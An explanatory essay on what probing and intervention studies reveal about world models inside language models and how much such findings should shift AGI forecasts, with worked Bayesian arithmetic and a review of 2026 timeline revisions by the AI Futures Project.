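# Which findings about language model world models should move AGI timelines

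## World models, AGI timelines and why people connect them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots, coding agents and automated research assistants all run on such programs, so anyone forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive has to take a view on what language models have learned. AGI loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Some researchers study what language models have learned directly, by looking inside them for *world models*, which are internal structures that represent the states of some domain, such as a game board or a street map, and how those states change. Forecasters cite the findings to support both early and late dates for AGI.

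### How a language model works

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At the start of training, these probabilities are useless. Developers run the model over a huge amount of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 1.39 if the probability was 25%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes (billions of them in a large model), in the direction that would have lowered the penalty.

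This procedure doesn't specify how the model should get its predictions right. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the fragment "The best pet is a". A model could favor "dog" just by counting which words follow the fragment in a big enough library. Counting does much worse on the record of a chess game, because after a couple of dozen moves the game has usually never occurred before. A predictor that kept track of the board would have a large advantage. Training might produce something that tracks the board or a collection of shallower tricks that mostly work, and finding out which requires examining the finished model.

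Next-token prediction is only the first stage of training for the models people use. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) credits this sequence with broad abilities in reasoning and tool use. Many of the small models that researchers build for experiments go through only the first stage.

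The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it back in. Part of every layer brings in information from earlier tokens, so when "bank" follows "water", "mud" and "fish", its list comes to represent the side of a river. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's *activations*. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

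A list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. Beckmann and Queloz describe a widely held hypothesis that models encode a feature of the input, such as the text being about a particular bridge, as a direction in this space. Models also seem to represent more features than there are axes by letting the directions overlap slightly. A researcher who inspects one number at a time will therefore usually learn very little.

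### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small predictor that a researcher trains to read some fact from activations. Suppose the input is a list of turns in a taxi ride, and the researcher knows where the taxi is after each turn. She runs thousands of rides through the model, saves the activations from one layer, and fits a formula that predicts the taxi's position from them. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum:

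prediction = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where the a's are the activations and the researcher's fitting procedure chooses b and the w's. She then checks the formula on rides that played no part in the fitting. The formula has to be simple, because an elaborate one could work out the position from the turns by itself, and its success would then reflect the probe's own work.

Even when a simple probe performs well, its success is evidence only that a model's activations carry information about something, not that the model represents it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right instrument one might recover the word from the ripples, but that gives no reason to think the pond represents the word. They list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for calling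 a pattern of activations a representation. The pattern has to carry information about the thing, influence behavior in a way that suits the task, and be able to misrepresent the thing.

To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers perform an *intervention*, which means they edit activations partway through a computation and observe the output. The crudest intervention switches off a group of activations and measures what gets worse. Activation patching is more informative and takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and gets "Berlin". In the third run, she uses the Germany sentence again but replaces one component's activations with those saved from the France run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information that helps produce the answer.

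Researchers can also push a model's activations along a chosen direction. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that tracked the Golden Gate Bridge and set it to ten times its normal maximum. The model, which had previously said it had no physical form, then said it was the bridge when asked about its form.

### Four things "it has a world model" can mean

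The statement that a language model has a world model can amount to any of these claims, in rising order of how much they promise about the model's abilities:

1. Decodable: an outsider can read the state of the domain from the model's activations.
2. Used: the model's output depends on that internal state.
3. Consistent: the model treats equivalent situations alike and tells different ones apart.
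4. Carries over: the model applies the same structure to new tasks.

A taxi driver's knowledge of a city can illustrate all of them. London's licensed taxi drivers often train for four years and learn the layout of more than 25,000 streets, according to *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* (Woollett and Maguire, 2010). Bus drivers work in the same city on a limited set of routes. A passenger on a familiar trip cannot tell whether the driver has a map of London in mind or a long list of memorized turns.

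*The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding* quotes a London driver who, recalling a request for Guy's Hospital, pointed in the right direction and described the feeling of seeing through all the buildings. An observer could have decoded the hospital's direction from the driver's arm. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model in a neural network similarly. In their definition, s is the state of the world, α(s) is the input it produces, f is the network's computation up to some layer, and g is a simple probe. The layer contains a world model if g(f(α(s))) matches some simple description of s.

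They add two conditions to keep this from being trivial. First, it must not be possible to recover the state with an equally simple function of the raw input. If a sat-nav on the dashboard displays the taxi's position, recovering that position from the driver's eye movements shows little about the driver. Second, the task must not directly require reporting the state, as it would if the driver's job were to call out coordinates.

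A taxi driver might know exactly where Guy's Hospital is and still follow the sat-nav. One could test whether the driver uses that knowledge by misleading them about where the taxi is and seeing whether the next turn suits the false position. This kind of test is easier on a network because researchers can edit its activations directly. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the review was favorable. The network wrote negative text when experimenters fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The unit did not determine which character came next, so it explained only one aspect of the output. Most claims that a model uses a world model also explain only part of its output.

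Consistency concerns what happens across many situations. A driver who reaches Trafalgar Square from the Strand can make the same onward journeys as one who reaches it from Whitehall. Someone who had only memorized routes might know how to continue in one case and be lost in the other. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) defined this requirement precisely in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using taxi rides in Manhattan as one of their settings. If two sequences of turns end at the same intersection, the model must accept the same continuations after both. If they end at different intersections, it must accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. Getting the next turn right is weak evidence that a model meets this requirement. Two crossroads may both permit left, right and straight on, so a driver who confuses them can go on making legal turns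 for several blocks. An event such as a road closure that forces a detour can expose the mistake.

The most demanding claim is that a model's knowledge carries over to new tasks. A driver who knows the map can answer questions no passenger has asked, such as which of two landmarks is closer in a straight line. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with Kepler and Newton. Kepler's ellipses predicted where the planets would be but didn't help with other problems, while Newton's laws gave the same orbits as well as forces and much else. To test which kind of knowledge a model has, they give it a small amount of data on a new task that depends on the same underlying state, then look at how it fills in the rest. The kinds of rule a learner tends to infer from so little data are its *inductive bias*.

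Human experts also have mixed results on this test. Woollett and Maguire showed 20 taxi drivers and 18 other men film of an unfamiliar Irish town, and the drivers were better at planning routes through it and drawing a map of it. But when the drivers had to learn a made-up district inserted into London, shown in photographs of Bath, they did worse than they had with the Irish town. So a claim that knowledge carries over is incomplete without a description of the new task.

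Proving a higher claim on the list does not necessarily prove the lower ones. Decoding and use concern a model's internals, while researchers usually test consistency and carrying over from behavior alone. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table of move sequences. The program would be perfectly consistent, but they would not say it had a model of the game. They also allow for world models that operate only on some inputs, and for networks that combine a real world model with brittle rules of thumb. Careful follow-up studies found that combination in Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

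### Other uses of the term

Outside this line of work, "world model" often means something else. In model-based reinforcement learning, it is a function that engineers deliberately build or train to predict the next state from the current state and an action, usually alongside a second function that predicts the reward. An agent can use the model to try out plans before acting. Its designers know where it is, so nobody has to search for it. Li and colleagues' definition covers only the representation of states and leaves the effects of actions for later work. A successful probe for the current state is therefore no evidence that the network can simulate what would happen next.

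Developers of video generators use the term "world model" for systems that produce realistic footage, some of which don't represent actions. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while a reinforcement-learning practitioner asks whether it improves performance on a task. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six different research objects called world models.

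Recent surveys have not found a definition of "world model" that everyone accepts. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) say in *World Models* that none exists, and Zhu calls the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Under the formal definition in *From Tokens to States* (2026), every language model is a world model, because the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of a token, and the transition adds that token to the text. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reserves the term for compressed models of how the physical world changes, which would exclude even a perfect internal chessboard. Two people can therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether language models have world models, only because they define the term differently.

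### Timelines and milestones

In this field, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. It gives the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by each year. The median is the year when that probability passes 50%. The probability need not ever reach 100%, since a forecaster may think the milestone might never arrive.

An AGI forecast has to specify a milestone, because the term "AGI" alone does not. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term once belonged to technical papers and that its meaning has slipped. Lee (2026) shows the resulting problem in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article whose title asks whether the "AGI 2027" prediction will ever be graded. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI for 2027 without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters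 that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Its median date was 2050. Without a definition from Benaich, readers can't tell how much of the 23-year gap comes from disagreement about AI and how much from different meanings of "AGI".

Other forecasters choose narrower events. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", uses several, including the *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. An AI could reach SAR without being able to rewire a house, so someone could without contradiction give SAR, say, a 70% chance by 2030 and a robot electrician only 10%. Evidence that language models misjudge how objects move could matter a good deal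 for the robot's date and hardly at all for SAR, which depends on skills such as writing code and choosing experiments.

### Where the two subjects meet

The argument over world models grew out of an older one about whether language models are "stochastic parrots" that string likely words together. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still describes that debate as central to research on language. In discussions of AGI timelines, some people take the world models that researchers have found inside language models as a sign that no basic obstacle remains between present methods and AGI. Others take the absence or incoherence of such structures as a sign that AGI needs a new idea. They include the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who, according to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), wants architectures built around world models instead.

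## How much a finding should change a forecast

Both sides of that argument treat findings about world models as evidence about whether present methods are enough. The *current-approach hypothesis* is that language models, improved by known kinds of training, scale and tools, will reach a given milestone without a fundamentally new idea. The *new-idea hypothesis* is that the milestone requires at least one such idea. A finding about game boards or street maps affects forecast dates mainly by making one of these hypotheses more credible. Simple arithmetic shows how far the dates should then move, and a finding that sounds momentous may change a forecast by only a few percentage points.

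### Splitting a forecast into two cases

Let p be the probability that a forecaster gives to the current-approach hypothesis. Let F_C(t) be the chance of reaching the milestone by date t if that hypothesis is true, and F_N(t) the chance if the new-idea hypothesis is true. The overall forecast is

F(t) = p·F_C(t) + (1 − p)·F_N(t)

Statisticians call this a mixture. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Oxford researcher Toby Ord suggests blending the forecasts of three experts who disagree instead of choosing one of them.

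For one milestone and one date, if p = 0.7, F_C = 0.8 and F_N = 0.3, the forecast is 0.56 + 0.09, or 65%. These inputs are illustrative, and many people would dispute this value of p. Fortune (2025) reported a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That suggests a lower p, but it doesn't directly give a value. The respondents answered before coding agents became dependable, and the current-approach hypothesis allows for better training and tools as well as scale.

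### From a finding to percentage points

The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is its probability under the current-approach hypothesis divided by its probability under the new-idea hypothesis. By Bayes' theorem, a forecaster should convert p to odds and multiply them by this ratio. For example, a p of 0.7 means odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. A finding with a ratio of 4 raises the odds to 9.33, and the new p is 9.33/10.33, or 0.903.

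If the finding changes p and leaves F_C and F_N alone, subtracting the old forecast from the new one gives

change in F = (new p − old p)·(F_C − F_N)

The gap between F_C and F_N is 0.5 here, so the forecast moves by half as much as p does.

| Likelihood ratio | New p | New forecast | Change, in points | Change if p had started at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.737 | 66.8% | +1.8 | +1.8 |
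| 4 | 0.903 | 75.2% | +10.2 | +16.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.538 | 56.9% | −8.1 | −5.4 |

The last column is for a skeptic who agrees about F_C and F_N but doubts present methods. The skeptic should move further on strong good news and less on bad news. The forecast can't exceed F_C, so someone who starts at 0.7 and becomes certain that present methods suffice gains only 15 points.

A forecaster has to estimate the likelihood ratio for a result about world models by imagining each hypothesis and asking how often it would produce such a result. Past expectations help constrain the estimate. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of the year's evidence, Rob Wiblin (2026) called it impressive that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months, but he didn't change his forecast because he had expected that trend to continue. A result the forecaster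 expected can't raise the forecast much, because learning it can multiply p by at most 1 divided by the probability they had given it. If that probability was 95%, p can rise from 0.7 to at most 0.7/0.95, or 0.737, which raises the forecast by at most 1.8 points.

Surprise alone isn't enough, though. A result that is equally surprising under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing.

### What a test is worth before anyone runs it

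Suppose researchers plan a test that a language model would pass with probability 0.8 under the current-approach hypothesis and 0.4 under the new-idea hypothesis. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise the forecast by 6.2 points. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6, or one third, and would lower it by 13.1 points.

The chance of a pass is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68%. The expected absolute change is 0.68 × 6.2 + 0.32 × 13.1, or 8.4 points. The expected signed change is zero, since the likely small gain balances the unlikely larger loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule that the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the old probability. Its example of breaking the rule is the witch trials, where running away proved the accused's guilt and staying meant the devil had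 held her there. Anyone who would take a successful probe as a sign that AGI is near must be ready to take a failed one as a sign that it is further away. It helps to write down the size of both changes in advance.

Forecasting researchers have measured how informative questions are in a similar way. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecasts. An event that would change a forecast a lot still scored poorly if it was very unlikely to happen. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

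Their measure is not the absolute change but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a forecast that moves from f to g is

g·ln(g/f) + (1 − g)·ln((1 − g)/(1 − f))

They average this over the possible answers and divide by the most anyone could learn, which is the amount they would learn from the answer to the ultimate question. On that scale, the imaginary test would remove about 2.7% of the uncertainty in the 65% forecast. The best question in their own comparison, which was on a different subject, scored 6.3%. Even learning for certain which hypothesis is true would remove only 18%, because the milestone could come early or late under either hypothesis.

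Even if a test is expected to change a forecast a lot, it is useful only to people whose decisions could depend on the result. The philosopher Brian Skyrms compares the expected value of the best choice now with the expected value of choosing after seeing the result. Suppose a foundation will fund a slow project only if the chance of the milestone by the date is below 60%. At the current forecast of 65%, it declines. A failed test would lower the forecast to 52% and reverse that decision, so the test has value. If the cutoff were 40%, neither result could change the decision, and the foundation would have no reason to pay for the test.

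### When known abilities already contain the news

Suppose a sprinkler usually runs at night, and the sidewalk is slippery when it runs. Hearing that it is night makes a slippery sidewalk more likely. But for someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on, the hour adds nothing. This is the example in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, also by Yudkowsky, and the name for the relation is *screening off*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives the formal condition. C screens off A from B when A and B are independent given C:

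P(A and B | C) = P(A | C)·P(B | C)

A model's visible abilities can do the same to a discovery about its insides. Keep the test from before, and let it measure whether a model can plan routes through a city. Add a probe that finds a street map inside 90% of models that pass and 30% of models that fail, whichever hypothesis is true. A forecaster who hears only that the probe succeeded can work out how likely that was:

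- under the current-approach hypothesis, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
- under the new-idea hypothesis, 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54

The likelihood ratio is 1.44, which raises the forecast by 3.6 points. If the forecaster already knew that the model had passed the route-planning test, the probe's success would have a probability of 0.9 under both hypotheses. Its likelihood ratio would then be 1, so it would add nothing to the 6.2 points the forecast had already gained from the test result.

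The example depends on the phrase "whichever hypothesis is true". If finding the map also showed how well the model would handle untried tasks, the finding would still carry some weight. But forecasters today know a great deal about what models can do. Wiblin notes that AI agents became useful in late 2025 without any progress he could see on supposed blockers such as world models. Anyone who had argued that agents would stay useless until models had better world models should have dropped that argument when the agents started working, without waiting for a new probe.

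### When the two hypotheses agree about dates

The gap F_C − F_N matters as much as the change in p. For a date a year away, F_C might be 0.1 and F_N 0.02. A finding with a ratio of 4 would then add 1.6 points instead of 10.2. The gap may also be small for a date several decades away, because researchers would have had plenty of time to find a missing idea.

The change could be small even for the 2030s. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI and asks how long a replacement would take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that says a wait that has already lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally big advance within three years and a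 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

This is a crude estimate of when an invention will arrive, not when AGI will. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that most of that time went into scaling, and that companies already have the computing power to try a new idea at full size. He also assumes that one advance would be enough. Still, his argument shows why a low p doesn't by itself imply a late date. If F_N were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the finding with a ratio of 4 would add only 4.1 points, and the dispute about world models would matter much less to the forecast.

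### Five questions for any finding

The arithmetic comes down to these questions:

1. Which milestone is the forecast about?
2. What kind of system did the researchers study?
3. How much likelier is the result under one hypothesis than under the other?
4. Do abilities that forecasters already know about screen it off?
5. Do the hypotheses give different chances for the date in question?

The milestone comes first because p, F_C and F_N can all differ between milestones, such as the superhuman AI researcher and the robot electrician. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists using the same words to forecast different things and assuming that capabilities arrive together among the common errors.

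### Double counting, small models and failed probes

A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only when the findings are independent given each hypothesis. In the route-planning example, multiplying the test's 2 by the probe's 1.44 gives 2.89 and adds 8.5 points to the forecast, when the correct increase is 6.2 points. Counting five papers on one Othello network as five discoveries is the same mistake. For each new finding, the forecaster should ask how likely it was under each hypothesis *given the findings already counted*. McCaslin and colleagues point out that nobody can work out the combined value of two conditions without knowing how they relate, so they asked their forecasters about combinations of outcomes as well as single ones.

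Another mistake is to treat a small model, trained for one experiment, as a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time. A success in a small model shows that a kind of training can produce a certain structure, but a failure may come from too little data, too few parameters, or the lack of later training stages that commercial models go through. Suppose a result from a frontier model would have a probability of 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under the other. If there is only a 50% chance that the small model is a good guide to frontier models, and its result otherwise has a probability of 0.5 under either hypothesis, the probabilities become 0.65 and 0.35. The ratio between them falls from 4 to 1.86, and the gain falls from 10.2 points to 5.6.

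It is also easy to overreact to a failed probe. The model may store the information in a different layer, or in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Suppose a probe finds a representation 60% of the time when one exists and reports one 10% of the time when none does. A failure is then 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, times as likely if the representation is absent, which would raise an even chance of absence only to 69%. If the representation exists with probability 0.8 under the current-approach hypothesis and 0.4 under the new-idea hypothesis, knowing for certain that it is absent would lower the forecast by 13.1 points, while the failed probe lowers it by 3.75.

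### Evidence about speed

Some evidence changes how fast we should expect progress to be if present methods work, but doesn't change p. Wiblin argued in January 2026 that more than half of the previous year's gains might have come from letting models compute for longer on each question, which would have made further progress expensive. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then found that on one set of tasks the cost of using AI had stayed at around 3% of the cost of hiring a person, even as the tasks grew longer. Wiblin took this as a reason to expect AGI sooner, but it has little to do with whether a fundamental idea is missing.

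Such evidence changes the forecast by p·(new F_C − old F_C). Raising F_C from 0.8 to 0.85 adds 3.5 points, about as much as a finding about world models with a ratio of 1.4. Some news about speed should raise F_N too. For example, if AI systems are making research faster, they may also help someone find a missing idea sooner. Raising F_N from 0.3 to 0.4 adds another 3 points and narrows the gap between F_C and F_N, so later findings about world models would move the forecast less.

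## What forecasters rely on and what they call cruxes

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026 and published its reasons each time, mostly evidence about speed. The revisions started from the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, which forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The forecast moved later in large part because the group had come to expect less help from AI in research before coding was fully automated.

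### April: the length of tasks

The first revision concerned the *automated coder*, a milestone a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

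METR times people on a large set of software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model usually succeeds on tasks that take people a couple of minutes and fails more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time people need and β sets how steeply success falls off. The *time horizon* h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, and the model itself may finish them much faster.

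The doubling time for horizons had been getting shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days over the longer record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Nine more doublings would take 49.5 months at Kokotajlo's old estimate and 36 at his new one.

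Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, measured at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. The group's full model is more elaborate than this arithmetic, but a fair share of the April revision seems to have come from his impression of Opus 4.6.

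Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons probably overstates progress, but this can't explain why horizons kept doubling quickly after models had passed 30 minutes.

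### August: coding speed-up and revenue

By August, the forecasters had become less willing to rely on task length alone. They did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other measures, one of which was based on revenue. They fitted a curve relating the leading developer's revenue to its models' capability, then guessed how much a developer would be earning when it reached the milestone.

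They gave more weight to coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u today and U at the milestone, and the quantity doubles every d months, then

wait = d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. These give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which ends in May 2028.

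The most uncertain number is today's uplift. A METR experiment found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave estimates with a geometric mean of 4, which Lifland and colleagues suspected was too high. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 would put the automated coder in spring 2029, and an uplift of 4 in autumn 2027.

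After weighing all three measures, Kokotajlo had a median of November 2027 and Lifland one of January 2030. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, chose January 2029. The forecasters were somewhat encouraged by how closely the methods agreed. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. The uncertainty also remained large. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

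### November: faster progress at Anthropic

The biggest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

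The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

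METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Readers therefore have to decide how far to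 trust METR's judgment as well as its numbers.

The AI Futures Project put considerable trust in METR's figures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Observing a result that had a 4% probability can make another hypothesis up to 25 times as probable, so a big revision was reasonable if METR was right.

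Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. All the authors now thought SAR would likely arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Simple extrapolations of several trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among runs of the full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median SAR date was February 2027. The dates were later among runs that also matched a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026.

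Forecasters who had expected something like this changed their views less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) made only minor updates and pointed out that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of just 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

| Update | Main new evidence | Milestone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Task length | Automated coder, median | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
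| August | Coding uplift and revenue | Automated coder, median | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 |
| November | METR's assessment of Anthropic | SAR | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 | All authors: likely during 2027 |

The August dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It was unclear whether the earlier dates assumed this too, so the comparison with August is not exact.

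### No probes among the inputs

None of the methods behind these forecasts uses results about internal representations, such as those from probes, interventions or tests of whether a model's map of a city is consistent. Besides task length, the April reasons were revenue, the opinions of researchers at AI companies, and a comparison with the "AI 2027" scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The November extrapolations used estimates of the models' research judgment, employees' reports of uplift, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated, and benchmark scores.

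Such a result could still affect a forecast through the adjustments forecasters make by hand. In August, Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for unknown limitations of the forecasting model and for shortages of training data. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknowns. Someone convinced that language models lack a coherent picture of the world could argue for a larger cut.

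### Cruxes about abilities

A *crux* is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's forecast. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (June 2024), by a researcher who writes as eggsyntax, gives one of the clearest statements of a crux for timelines: whether language models can reason generally, meaning think carefully step by step and do so in unfamiliar situations. If they can't, and neither scale nor tools will fix it, then AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away. If they can, it becomes much more plausible that further scaling will soon produce an AI that can do a researcher's job.

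The evidence against general reasoning at the time included failures at rearranging colored blocks, scheduling meetings and solving the visual puzzles of the ARC benchmark. eggsyntax gave these probabilities:

- Models will keep improving at the block and ARC puzzles as they scale: 75%.
- Language models alone will reach ARC's grand-prize score of 85% before systems that combine them with other programs: 10%.
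- The next generation of models, with simple tools, will reach that score: 60%.
- The generation after that will do so: 75%.
- The current architecture, with tools, will improve until it can do original AI research: 65%.

The last number is the one that matters most for timelines, and eggsyntax held it loosely, declining to bet on it in either direction.

Four months later, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on the block puzzles, even with disguised wording. eggsyntax published an update arguing that several of the strongest reasons for doubt no longer held. In a review 18 months after the original essay, eggsyntax still considered general reasoning a crux but wrote that essentially all the specific evidence that had seemed most compelling had stopped applying to frontier models within those four months.

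In the introduction to the post series *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax says the question has been answered "to my satisfaction". eggsyntax now estimates an 85% chance that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they will reach AGI, provided that progress meets no unexpected obstacle such as a shortage of data. Contributing to research is easier than doing original research, but even if the two standards were the same, moving from 65% to 85% would take a combined likelihood ratio of only about 3.

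The mistake in interpreting the skeptical evidence was to infer from current models' failure at a task that models of this kind can't do it. Models often fail at a task shortly before they learn to do it, whether or not present methods can lead to AGI, so a failure that hasn't yet persisted in a new generation of models should move a forecast much less than one that has.

Other doubts about ability are harder to test. In the 2025 dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) argued to Abram Demski that doing well at tasks people already understand is weak evidence that a system can create important new concepts. A benchmark with an answer key can't settle whether a system has that ability.

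### Cruxes about learning

People get better at a job by doing it, an ability called *continual learning*. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it loses whatever it picks up during a task unless that remains in the text in front of it or developers train it again. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* centers on continual learning. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by having a student try once, writing down what went wrong and handing the notes to a new student who has never played. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar role.

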